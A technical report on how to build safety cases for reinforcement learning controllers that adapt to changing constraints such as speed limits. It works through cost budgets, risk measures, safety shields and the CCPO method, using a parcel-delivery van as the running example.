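# Assurance requirements for reinforcement learning policies that adapt to changing safety constraints

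## Policies, changing constraints and the case for trusting them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many attempts learns a rule for choosing actions that score well. This rule, called a policy, maps what a machine observes to what it does. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists drone racing and four-legged walking among the tasks that learned policies have handled.

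A machine that works around people also has to respect constraints, which are limits on behaviour that must hold whatever the score, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from a pedestrian. Most training methods fix the constraint in advance, but a constraint-adaptive policy adjusts its behaviour to the constraint currently in force, without retraining. This is useful in driving, where a vehicle that kept to city-centre limits on an empty motorway would be needlessly slow. The difficulty is that somebody must show, before the vehicle goes on the road, that it will respect every limit it may meet there.

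### How a machine learns a policy

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the machine is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. Take a small driverless van that delivers parcels in a British town. Its state includes its position and speed, the layout of the road and the distance to the nearest person. Its actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and its reward might be the ground it covers towards the next address. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward over a trip of $T$ steps:

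$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\,r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for an average over the ways a trip can unfold under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

Schoellig and colleagues give a small example in which a program learns to move a cart so that a hinged pole swings upright and stays balanced. The program can push the cart left, push it right, or do nothing. The reward is highest when the pole is vertical and nearly still and the cart is in the middle of its track. The program occasionally picks an action at random, because otherwise it might never find a better one. Its scores fluctuate during training and sometimes get worse for a while, but the finished policy swings the pole up quickly and keeps it there.

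A van cannot safely learn like that in a street, so developers usually train the policy in a simulator and then move it to the real machine. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) treat the simulator as the source of the training data and assess it as an engineer would assess a dataset. They ask whether it reproduces real dynamics, whether it covers the environment in which the machine will work, and whether the simulated observations match what the deployed machine will observe.

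Even a good simulator does not guarantee anything about the policy trained in it. The most common methods are model-free, meaning the program learns what to do without first building a model of how the machine moves. Schoellig and colleagues compare learning methods by their safety and stability guarantees, and list "none intrinsic" for model-free methods.

### A second signal for safety

A designer could try to put safety into the reward, by taking points off whenever the van passes too close to somebody. Training would then trade close passes against minutes saved, at whatever exchange rate the designer happened to choose. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a second signal, a cost $c(s,a)$ that is zero for acceptable behaviour and positive for unwanted behaviour, and it puts a ceiling $B$ on the expected total:

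$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le B$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ has the same form as $J_r(\pi)$, with the cost $c$ in place of the reward $r$.

The ceiling is the cost budget, which many papers call the cost threshold. Suppose the van incurs a cost of 1 for each tenth of a second above the speed limit, with no discounting. A budget of 20 then allows two seconds of speeding per trip on average. Because the budget caps an average, a policy can stay within it and still take individual unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

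OpenAI argued for this formalism when it presented Safety Gym, a set of simulated training environments. Its example was a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving quickly but must meet traffic safety standards. The formalism also suits developers who cannot let a policy experiment at all. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the same problem for a policy that must learn from a fixed set of recordings.

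Imrie and colleagues set numerical requirements for a simulated goods vehicle controlled by a learned policy. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per unit of time. The probability that it reaches its destination before the energy runs out must be at least 0.6. It may spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo, and a third requirement attaches a probability of 0.1 to collisions with an obstacle. The success rate and the energy supply come from domain knowledge, and the limit of 20 time steps comes from a hazard analysis at the start of development, after which the requirements stay the same.

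Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the figure move. Their policy receives the budget as an extra input, and the training problem becomes one of finding a single policy that is the best available for each budget in a whole set $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid B)=\arg\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le B,\qquad\text{for every }B\in\mathcal{B}$$

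In assurance terms, $\mathcal{B}$ is a constraint range, the set of constraint values for which the developer claims the system is safe. Most of the difficulty comes from the words "for every", because training collects data at only a few budgets and the policy has to behave properly at all the budgets in between.

### What can change around a delivery van

The van leaves a road with a 30 mph limit and turns into a street with a 20 mph limit and no pavement, where people walk in the road. The recommended passing clearance also increases. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of the official British guide for road users, recommends leaving at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and at least 2 metres, at low speed, when passing a pedestrian walking in the road. A driver who cannot leave that much room should wait behind.

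The simplest change is in the limit, the number itself. Thirty becomes twenty and 1.5 becomes 2, while speed and clearance remain the quantities that matter. There is a trap in the vocabulary here, because the number on the road sign is different from the cost budget. The sign's number sits inside the cost function:

$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the van's speed exceeds } v_{\lim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

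When the van passes the sign, $v_{\lim}$ falls from 30 to 20. The budget $B$, which limits how much speeding the policy may accumulate, may stay the same even though the definition of speeding has changed. So a policy that can follow any cost budget in a range may not have learned to follow different speed limits. Much of the research on adaptive policies varies the budget, so an engineer who wants to use it for a van has to check whether the policy takes $B$ or $v_{\lim}$ as its input.

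A change in the rule goes further, because it changes what kind of behaviour counts as a violation. After a "No Overtaking" sign, the van may not pass a slow vehicle, however much room it leaves. No speed limit or clearance value can express that rule. The cost function needs a new term, and a policy whose inputs are a speed and a distance has no input for it.

Physical conditions can change while every sign and rule stays the same. In the mathematics this is a change in the probabilities that take the van from one state to the next. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* puts stopping distances in the wet at no less than double those on a dry road, and warns that on ice they can be ten times as long. To slow from speed $v_1$ to speed $v_2$ at a steady deceleration $b$, a vehicle needs a distance of

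$$d=\frac{v_1^2-v_2^2}{2b}$$

Slowing from 30 mph to 20 mph means going from 13.4 to 8.9 metres per second. If the van can brake at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, it needs about 8 metres to do this. It needs 17 metres on a wet road with half that braking, and 83 metres on ice with a tenth of it. If the 20 mph sign comes into view 50 metres ahead, the van can slow down in time on the dry or wet road. On ice, no policy can slow it from 30 mph to 20 mph by the time it reaches the sign, so it can comply only if it is already travelling more slowly when the sign comes into view.

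The context is the set of conditions that determine which constraint applies and what the machine can physically do to meet it. The constraint and the machine's capabilities often change together. Rain reduces a car's grip, which lengthens its stopping distance, and it also changes the constraint, because the Highway Code advises drivers to give pedestrians and cyclists more space in bad weather.

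### Adaptive, robust, retrained and continually learning policies

An adaptive policy is one of several answers to a changing constraint, and each answer leaves the developer with something different to prove.

A robust policy has one behaviour for all conditions. For the van, this could mean driving at 20 mph and leaving 2 metres everywhere. Developers usually make a policy robust to physical conditions through domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies quantities such as grip and mass throughout training so that the policy learns to cope with the whole range. The developer then has only one behaviour to examine and need not worry about whether the van has read a sign correctly. The drawback is lower performance. Yao and colleagues note that stricter constraints generally mean lower reward, and Schoellig and colleagues add that it is hard to predict how much performance a robust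 design will lose. A policy can also combine the two approaches. It might, for example, be robust to grip and adaptive to the speed limit.

Another approach is to train a separate policy for each constraint and switch between them. A developer can then examine each policy against its own limit. Yao and colleagues reject this for most practical uses because it takes too much data. It also leaves gaps between the constraints. A van with one policy for 20 mph and another for 30 has none for a temporary limit of 25, and must fall back on the 20 mph policy. Where the rule itself has changed, though, retraining may be the only choice, and there are ways to speed it up. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use a single matrix of weights to separate what the network has learned about dynamics, rewards and costs. When the cost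 function changes, the developer refits that matrix instead of adapting the whole network. The result is still a new policy, so tests of the old one do not automatically apply to it.

A policy that keeps learning in service raises that problem continuously, because the controller in use may no longer be the one that passed its tests. Schoellig and colleagues list learning during operation while preserving guarantees as an open challenge in their field. *SafeAdapt* (2026) partly addresses this challenge with a method that first finds a region of parameter settings where every policy provably meets the original task's safety specification. After each learning step, it moves the parameters back inside that region. The proof covers only that specification, so a new speed limit would need its own proof.

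In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) uses a safety layer that forecasts the coming context, adjusts the constraints to suit it, and makes the vehicle more cautious when the learner may be too slow to adapt safely. In a simulated motorway merge, the layer led to fewer violations than fixed constraints did. Tomashevskiy says this result depends on a good estimate of the context and on the system being physically able to enforce the constraint.

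A constraint-adaptive policy in the strict sense falls between these. Its parameters stay fixed after training and only its input changes, so the developer can test the same policy that will run on the van. The developer has to test a family of behaviours, one for each value of the constraint, and the van's transitions between them.

### Assurance, the safety case and the seven claims

Assurance has a settled meaning in engineering. NIST, the US standards agency, takes its general definition from a 2019 international standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore requires a stated claim and grounds for believing it. A developer who feels confident in a van, or who has watched it drive well for a week, does not yet have assurance. In the standard's current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*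 (2025), an assurance case also contains claims supported by argument and evidence.

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A conventional safety case describes that environment as an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which the makers designed the system. A case for a constraint-adaptive policy must also describe the range of constraints, because showing that a van is safe under a 30 mph limit does not show that it is safe under every limit from 10 to 30 mph.

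*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine and defence all use them now. The UN regulation of June 2026 on automated driving also takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring performance after deployment, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.

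For learned policies, Imrie and colleagues divide the work into six stages, from setting the scope to deploying the model. Each stage yields a piece of argument with its evidence, and a failed check can send the team back to an earlier stage. Their worked example has fixed requirements throughout. Once the constraint can change, the argument needs more parts, which come down to seven claims:

1. The engineers have stated the constraint correctly.
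2. The policy obeys every value in the constraint range.
3. The system correctly identifies which value applies at each moment.
4. The machine stays safe while the value changes.
5. The evidence from tests and simulation carries over to the real machine.
6. A run-time layer catches the violations that remain.
7. The developer and the operator keep the argument valid for as long as the machine is in service.

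The van relies on all seven when it turns into the 20 mph street. Someone must have judged that 20 mph and 2 metres are the right figures and written them into the software so that they keep the Highway Code's meaning. The policy must drive at 20 or below when its input is 20, and a camera or map must supply that input. The van must slow from 30 to 20 in the distance available, and its tyres must grip as they did in the simulator. If the council later moves the sign or the operator fits different tyres, someone must notice that the old evidence no longer applies to the van.

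The run-time layer depends on the rest of the argument. Its main part is usually a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would lead to a violation. The filter that Schoellig and colleagues add to their cart's learned controller keeps the cart between two fixed points on its track. The van's filter needs the current speed limit, as the policy does, and if both take it from the same misread sign, the filter will allow the van to travel at 30.

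## What it means to satisfy a constraint

An assurance argument starts with the claim that the engineers have stated the constraint correctly, which takes more than choosing the right number. An engineer who writes "at most 20" must also say whether 20 limits the average over many trips, the total on almost any single trip, the average over the worst trips, or the value at every moment. A policy can meet one of these requirements and badly fail another.

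### Four readings

Take the total cost of one trip of $T$ steps, without discounting:

$$C=c(s_0,a_0)+c(s_1,a_1)+\dots+c(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$$

This total varies from trip to trip, because traffic and pedestrians vary and the policy may choose some actions at random. The expected-cost reading is the usual cost budget, which limits the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le B$$

Most constrained reinforcement learning uses this reading. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives as one reason that cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so the two are easy to combine in one training objective.

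The probability reading limits how often a trip may go over budget:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(C>B)\le\delta$$

With $B=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, at most one trip in 100 may have a total cost above 20. With $B=0$, the formula limits the chance of any violation during the trip. The period over which this chance is measured matters, because if every step carried an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, only 37% of 1,000-step trips would be free of one.

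The tail reading limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst trips. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, use the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{u}\Big\{u+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(C-u)^{+}\big]\Big\}\le B$$

The term $(C-u)^{+}$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $u$, or zero if it does not. With $\alpha=0.95$, the formula gives the average cost of the worst 5% of trips. The $u$ that achieves the minimum is the cost at which those worst trips begin.

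The every-moment reading does without a total. It needs a function $h(s)$ that is positive whenever the machine is breaking the limit, such as the van's speed minus the speed limit:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(h(s_t)\le 0\ \text{ for every } t\big)=1$$

Wachi and colleagues note that a version whose limit can differ from step to step covers a speed limit that changes during a drive.

### Two policies with the same average

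Suppose the budget is 20 and the van again incurs a cost of 1 for each tenth of a second above the speed limit. Under a steady policy, the van always slows down two seconds late, so every trip has a cost of exactly 20. Under an erratic policy, 95% of trips have a cost of 0 and the other 5% have a cost of 400, so the average cost is also $0.05\times 400=20$.

On one trip in twenty, the erratic policy drives at 30 mph for 40 seconds, covering more than 500 metres of a 20 mph street where people walk in the road. An operator might tolerate the steady policy until someone corrects its late braking, but could not defend the erratic one.

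| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 20 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| At most 5% of trips cost more than 20 | 0%, passes | 5%, passes |
| At most 1% of trips cost more than 20 | 0%, passes | 5%, fails |
| Worst 5% of trips average at most 20 | 20, passes | 400, fails |
| No speeding at any moment | Fails | Fails |

Under the probability reading, the erratic policy would still pass the 5% limit if its bad trips cost 4,000 each, because that reading limits only how often bad trips happen. Which policy is better also depends on what a unit of cost stands for. If each unit were a contact with a pedestrian, neither policy would be fit for use, but the steady one would hit somebody on every trip, while the erratic one would complete 95% of its trips without hitting anyone.

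Testing can easily miss the difference. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers can only estimate an expected cost, because they average a finite number of runs. The erratic policy has a 36% chance of completing 20 test trips without a bad one, which would make its measured average cost zero.

The costs of a learned policy are often concentrated in a few bad runs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, attribute this to cascading violations, since a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a hazardous position for the next few moments. They trained simulated robots on costs inferred from comparisons between pairs of runs, using the true costs in place of human judges. On a navigation task with a cost budget of 20, a standard cost model distinguished safe runs from unsafe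 ones with 85% accuracy but underestimated the cost of the worst runs, and the resulting policy had a true average cost of 27. A model that pushed the estimated cost of unsafe runs upwards was only slightly more accurate, at 87%, but its policy had an average cost of 18.5. So even a developer who cares only about the average cost needs to estimate the cost of the worst runs well.

The evidence for training on the tail as a remedy is mixed. He et al. trained a navigation policy under a CVaR constraint and compared it with six others in simulation. A method that constrains average cost had the lowest average cost, 1.17, and collided in 4.0% of runs. Their own policy averaged 1.52 and collided in 1.7%. The reported spread on both collision rates is 4.9 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance, and two other CVaR methods collided in 12% and 24% of runs. The cost function may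 explain part of the mismatch between cost and collisions. It adds 1 for each step the robot spends too close to an obstacle, and a collision ends the run, so a quick crash can produce a lower total cost than a slow, close pass. They also ran their policy on a physical Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot.

### Which reading implies which

If the cost $C$ is the number of violations, a policy that never breaks the limit has $C=0$ on every trip, so it satisfies the constraint under the other three readings for any budget.

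The tail reading implies both the expected-cost reading and a probability limit. The average cost of the worst 5% of trips is at least the average cost of all trips, so if the first is within budget, the second is too. If more than 5% of trips cost over 20, the worst 5% also average over 20. A CVaR limit of $B$ at level $\alpha$ therefore guarantees $\mathbb{P}(C>B)\le 1-\alpha$.

Neither the expected-cost reading nor the probability reading implies the other. Raising the erratic policy's bad trips to 4,000 lifts its average to 200 and leaves its probability of exceeding the budget at 5%. In the other direction, a policy that costs 21 on 95% of trips and 1 on the rest averages exactly 20 and goes over budget nearly every time. An average does put some limit on extreme trips, through Markov's inequality:

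$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(C\ge k)\le \frac{B}{k}$$

For $B=20$ and $k=400$, the bound is 5%, which the erratic policy reaches exactly. The expected-cost reading allows that policy, but it rules out any policy that is more likely to incur a cost of 400 or more.

An average is much more informative when the budget is far below 1. If each violating step costs 1, the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps, so an expected cost of at most 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of trips contain no violation. This budget is stricter than necessary for keeping violations to 1% of trips, because violations come in runs. A policy that breaks the limit on one trip in 100, for 50 steps at a time, meets the 1% requirement but has an expected cost of 0.5.

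Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this relationship to train policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone. They wanted to limit the probability of any violation during an episode. Training on that probability directly tended to stall, possibly because a single pass or fail per episode gives the learner so little information, so they trained on a very small cost budget instead. The policies ran on both machines. The height limit for the humanoid's crawling policy tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, a change the proofs do not directly cover. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some assumptions of their proofs, and that the safety guarantee is loose compared with the safety the robots achieved.

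### What discounting hides

Many training methods apply a discount factor to cost as well as reward. At a factor of 0.99, a cost at step 300 counts for about 5% of its value ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$). With steps of a tenth of a second, step 300 comes half a minute into the van's trip. If the van then speeds for 40 seconds, its undiscounted cost is 400, but its discounted cost is about 4.8, well within a budget of 20. A late violation can injure somebody as badly as an early one, so there is no safety reason to discount costs. Developers do it because it makes learning more stable.

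Some methods convert the budget to allow for this. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use the formula

$$d=B\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of 2. The conversion is exact if the cost is spread evenly over the trip. But a policy that speeds throughout the second half meets this limit, with a discounted cost of 0.65 measured from the start of the trip, even though its undiscounted cost is 500. Li, Kooij and Spaan reduce this problem by averaging the predicted future cost over states from the whole trip, so later states count too.

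Discounting also weakens the link between a small budget and the probability of a violation, and Mestres and colleagues prove by how much. For a 500-step episode, the length used for the humanoid, a discount factor of 0.99 loosens a guaranteed limit on the chance of a violation from 1% to about 30%. An assurance claim should therefore state the undiscounted cost, even if the training algorithm used a discounted one. The method of He and colleagues constrains the undiscounted total and uses discounting only inside the network that predicts cost.

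### Turning a budget into a limit at each step

A budget covers a whole trip, but the van has to decide now whether to take the next action. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy connects the two with the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (May 2026), a safety filter that shares the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. If the van has spent $C_t$ by step $t$, the most that its next action may cost is

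$$\tau_t=g_t\,\frac{B-C_t}{T-t+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The factor $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The shield allows the policy's action if its estimated cost is at most $\tau_t$. Otherwise, the shield uses the available action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle.

With a budget of 20 and 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.02. That is workable for a cost that rises gradually as the van gets closer to something. But when costs are only 0 or 1, as with speeding, a limit below 1 forbids every costly action. The van then incurs no cost, so its remaining budget stays at 20 while the number of remaining steps falls. Even with $g_t=1$, the limit reaches 1 only when about 20 steps are left. The budget was meant to allow two seconds of speeding at any point in the trip, but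 the limit forbids speeding for the first 98 seconds and allows it only during the last two.

Wachi and colleagues give an exact conversion from a total budget to a limit on each action. Without discounting, the total stays within budget if and only if each action uses no more than the remaining budget, $B-C_t$. Under that rule, the van could use its 20 units at any time and would then have none left. Splitting the budget into equal shares also keeps the total within it, but rules out many trips that the budget allows.

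The shield's guarantee also assumes that a fallback action with a low enough cost is always available. A van that reaches a 20 mph sign at 30 mph on ice has no such action. Checking only the cost of the next action cannot prevent this, because the van needed to slow down several seconds earlier. One way to look further ahead is to use a barrier function, which indicates whether the machine can still keep to the limit from its present state.

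Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four simulated driving environments, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The controller was a deep Q-network, a learned policy that chooses from a short list of actions. The shield cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, a reduction of 91.6%. The reduction was much smaller for motorway merging under the most changeable traffic, where the rate fell from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Oddly, the unshielded policy collided far less often there than in moderately changeable traffic, where its rate was 0.1992.

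These results support the use of a shield, but they provide little evidence about the budget formula. The paper compares the shielded policy only with the same policy unshielded, so a shield with a fixed limit might have done as well. It reports neither the budgets nor the shielded policy's rewards, so it is unclear how much the shield reduced driving performance.

### Choosing between a budget and a hard limit

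Budgets suit harm that accumulates, such as brake wear. An operator with many vans pays for the total wear and has no reason to care which trip caused it, so an average is the right measure. Discomfort also accumulates, and a policy that could never brake sharply would struggle in traffic. Exposure needs more care because it falls on a particular person or load. The simulated goods vehicle of Imrie and colleagues may spend at most 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. If one load spends 400 steps there and 19 others spend none, the average meets the limit but the one load is ruined, so the limit should apply to each trip or to the worst trips.

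A collision budget is a number of collisions that the developer accepts. A budget can also combine different harms on one scale, and a learner may exploit their relative weights by substituting one harm for another. When Li, Kooij and Spaan gave leaving the road a lower weight than a collision, their simulated car tended to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid other vehicles. A hard limit doesn't permit this substitution, but Wachi and colleagues note that it usually lowers reward. No one can demonstrate that a machine with imperfect sensors will avoid collisions with probability 1 in unpredictable traffic, so in practice a requirement on collisions tends to allow a very small probability of one.

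A policy trained with a very small cost budget can still exceed it. Li, Kooij and Spaan gave their driving policy a budget of 0.01 and assigned a cost of 10 to colliding or leaving the road. Without discounting, that allows one such event in 1,000 trips, or two in the 2,000 test runs of each scenario. The policy had 12 collisions and left the road twice at an intersection, and had 21 collisions at a T-junction. It had 99 collisions when overtaking, which they attribute partly to simulated vehicles that change lanes instantly and without signalling. They chose a budget near zero to push the cost as low as possible and expected the policy to exceed it during training, so the policy's safety has to be judged from the test results, not the budget.

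Even when a policy meets its budget, what that shows depends on the task. Li, Ruan and Geng normally gave their simulated robots different budgets for different tasks, then repeated the experiment with a budget of 20 for all of them. For the policy trained on true costs, the return (the total reward per episode) fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on an object-pushing task with a usual budget of 35, and from 8.96 to 2.62 on a button-pressing task with a usual budget of 40. For a running robot with a usual budget of 5, the new budget was looser. Its return rose by only 7% while its cost rose from 4.8 to 20.8, so it used up the extra allowance for little gain.

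The units of cost also differ between tasks. In the running task, a cost of 1 means one time step above a speed threshold, while in the button task it means a collision with an obstacle. A policy that "satisfies" the usual button budget of 40 still has about 38 collisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. Li, Ruan and Geng scaled the budgets to the difficulty of each task to make the comparison between algorithms informative, which is reasonable for a benchmark. A safety engineer instead has to set the budget according to the harm that people can accept, and then find out whether any policy can do the job within it.

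## How a policy takes a constraint as an input

Once the engineers have stated the constraint, they must show that the policy satisfies it at every value in its range, including values they did not use in training.

### Appending the budget and mixing policies

The simplest method appends the budget to the observation. The policy receives $(s,B)$ instead of $s$, and a standard algorithm trains it on episodes with different budgets. If those budgets are 20, 40 and 60, training does not determine what the policy does at 30. The network may also make little use of the budget, which is one number among many inputs. A developer with a fast simulator can fill most of the gaps by drawing a new budget for every episode. Yao and colleagues study the harder case, in which the developer can collect data at only a few budgets.

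Another method trains a separate policy at each of a few budgets and mixes their actions. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the trained budgets nearest to $B$, and their policies choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, the mixture is

$$a=\frac{B_2-B}{B_2-B_1}\,a_1+\frac{B-B_1}{B_2-B_1}\,a_2$$

Suppose the policy for a budget of 20 drives the van at 16 mph and the policy for 40 drives it at 20 mph. The formula gives 17 mph for a budget of 25. For a budget of 10, which lies outside the trained values, the weights become 1.5 and −0.5, and the formula gives 14 mph.

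Those speeds are sensible, but mixing steering commands can be unsafe. Suppose the stricter policy waits behind a cyclist while the looser one steers out and overtakes. A mixture for a budget of 25 steers out a quarter as far as the looser policy and may hit the cyclist, although both original policies were safe.

A policy can also receive the budget it has left, instead of the total for the trip. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, subtract each cost as it occurs and allow only actions whose lowest achievable future cost fits within the remainder. This works when the outcome of every action is certain, but the policy can run out of permitted actions when outcomes are random. Suppose the van has 1 unit left and can take a road that is equally likely to be clear, at no cost, or blocked, at a cost of at least 2. The expected cost is 1, so the rule allows the road. If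 the road is blocked, every remaining action has an expected cost of at least 2, so the rule forbids them all.

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when outcomes are random. For one of their tasks, ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, they trained the policy on historical ship tracks but did not test it on a vessel.

### Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization

Yao and colleagues describe their 2023 method, Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), as the first to learn by interacting with an environment and then adapt safely to unseen budgets without retraining. CCPO has three steps.

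The first step estimates what each action will lead to. Several policies, each with its own budget, collect data, and from these data the program learns one function for future reward and another for future cost. It splits each function into a part that depends on the situation and a part that depends on the budget:

$$Q_c(s,a\mid B)=\psi_c(s,a)\cdot z_c(B)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a\mid B)$ is the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy for budget $B$. $\psi_c$ and $z_c$ are lists of $M$ numbers, which the program multiplies pair by pair and adds up. Data from every budget help to train $\psi_c$. To estimate costs at an unseen budget of 30, the program only has to infer $z_c(30)$ from how $z_c$ varies across the trained budgets.

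The second step works out how the policy should change at each budget, including budgets for which there are no data. It looks for the action probabilities with the highest estimated reward, provided that the estimated cost stays within $B$ and the probabilities stay close to those of the current policy. The solution has the form

$$q_B(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s,B)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid B)-\lambda_B\,Q_c(s,a\mid B)}{\eta_B}\right)$$

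The number $\lambda_B$ is the penalty weight on cost, and $\eta_B$ controls how sharply the probabilities shift. The program finds both by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers can do reliably.

Suppose the van can overtake, with an estimated reward of 10 and cost of 30, or wait, with a reward of 8 and cost of 5. Under a strict budget, each unit of cost might lower an action's score by 0.2, so overtaking scores 4 and waiting scores 7. If $\eta_B=1$ and the two actions started out equally likely, waiting becomes about 20 times as likely as overtaking. Under a looser budget, each unit of cost might lower the score by only 0.05. Overtaking then scores 8.5 and waiting 7.75, and overtaking becomes about twice as likely as waiting.

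The third step trains one network by supervised learning. The network takes the state and budget as inputs and learns to reproduce the improved probabilities for all the sampled budgets at once. The second and third steps then repeat.

### The bound on violations

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's cost can exceed the budget it is given. In this report's notation for costs and budgets, it is

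$$J_c\big(\pi(\cdot\mid B)\big)-B\;\le\;\frac{q\,A_p}{N^{\beta_p}}\;\sigma K\sqrt{M}$$

$N$ is the number of training budgets, and $q$ depends on the chosen confidence level. $A_p$ and $\beta_p$ depend on $p$, the degree of a polynomial that appears in the assumptions:

- The value functions of the best possible policy split into situation and budget parts as in the first step, and no situation feature is larger than $K$.
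- Each number in $z_c(B)$ is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the budget plus a random error. The error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$.
- The training budgets divide the constraint range evenly.
- The requested budget lies inside that range.
- Training has produced good value functions, which the second step takes as given.

The assumption about the polynomial is the hardest to check. Three training budgets can determine a polynomial of degree two at most. The van may be unable to overtake below a certain budget, and its future cost would then change abruptly at that budget. No low-degree polynomial follows such a change closely, and the mismatch would be systematic rather than random. The formula also has no term for the network's error in fitting the improved probabilities in the third step.

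Even if every assumption holds, the bound covers only a discounted average, so it does not rule out rare but very bad trips. A developer would also need a value for $\sigma$ to turn the bound into a figure for a safety case, and nobody knows that value in advance for a real driving task.

### Results on simulated robots

Yao and colleagues trained simulated robots at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, then evaluated them at 13 budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. In the circle tasks, a ball, a car or a drone earned reward for circling but had to stay inside a region smaller than the target circle. In the run tasks, a drone or a four-legged "ant" earned reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed threshold. The speed threshold stayed fixed, and only the budget varied.

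The comparison included two policies with the budget appended to the observation, trained with the standard algorithms SAC and DDPG, and two mixtures of single-budget policies, trained with PPO and TRPO. The results are averaged over 50 episodes and 5 seeds (separate training runs with different random starting points). The table gives the average cost above budget, counting a run that stays within its budget as zero.

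| Task | CCPO | Appended, SAC | Appended, DDPG | Mixture, PPO | Mixture, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car, circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone, circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone, run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant, run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest excess cost on four of the five tasks, and caution alone does not explain this. On the drone's run task, it earned almost the same reward as the TRPO mixture (459 against 462) with a tiny fraction of the excess cost.

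On the ant's run task, the TRPO mixture was much safer than CCPO and earned only 5% less reward. Counting only the unseen budgets, it exceeded them by an average of 0.03, compared with 3.25 for CCPO. But on the drone's run task, the same mixing method exceeded unseen budgets by an average of 60, so a good result on one machine is little reason to trust the method on another.

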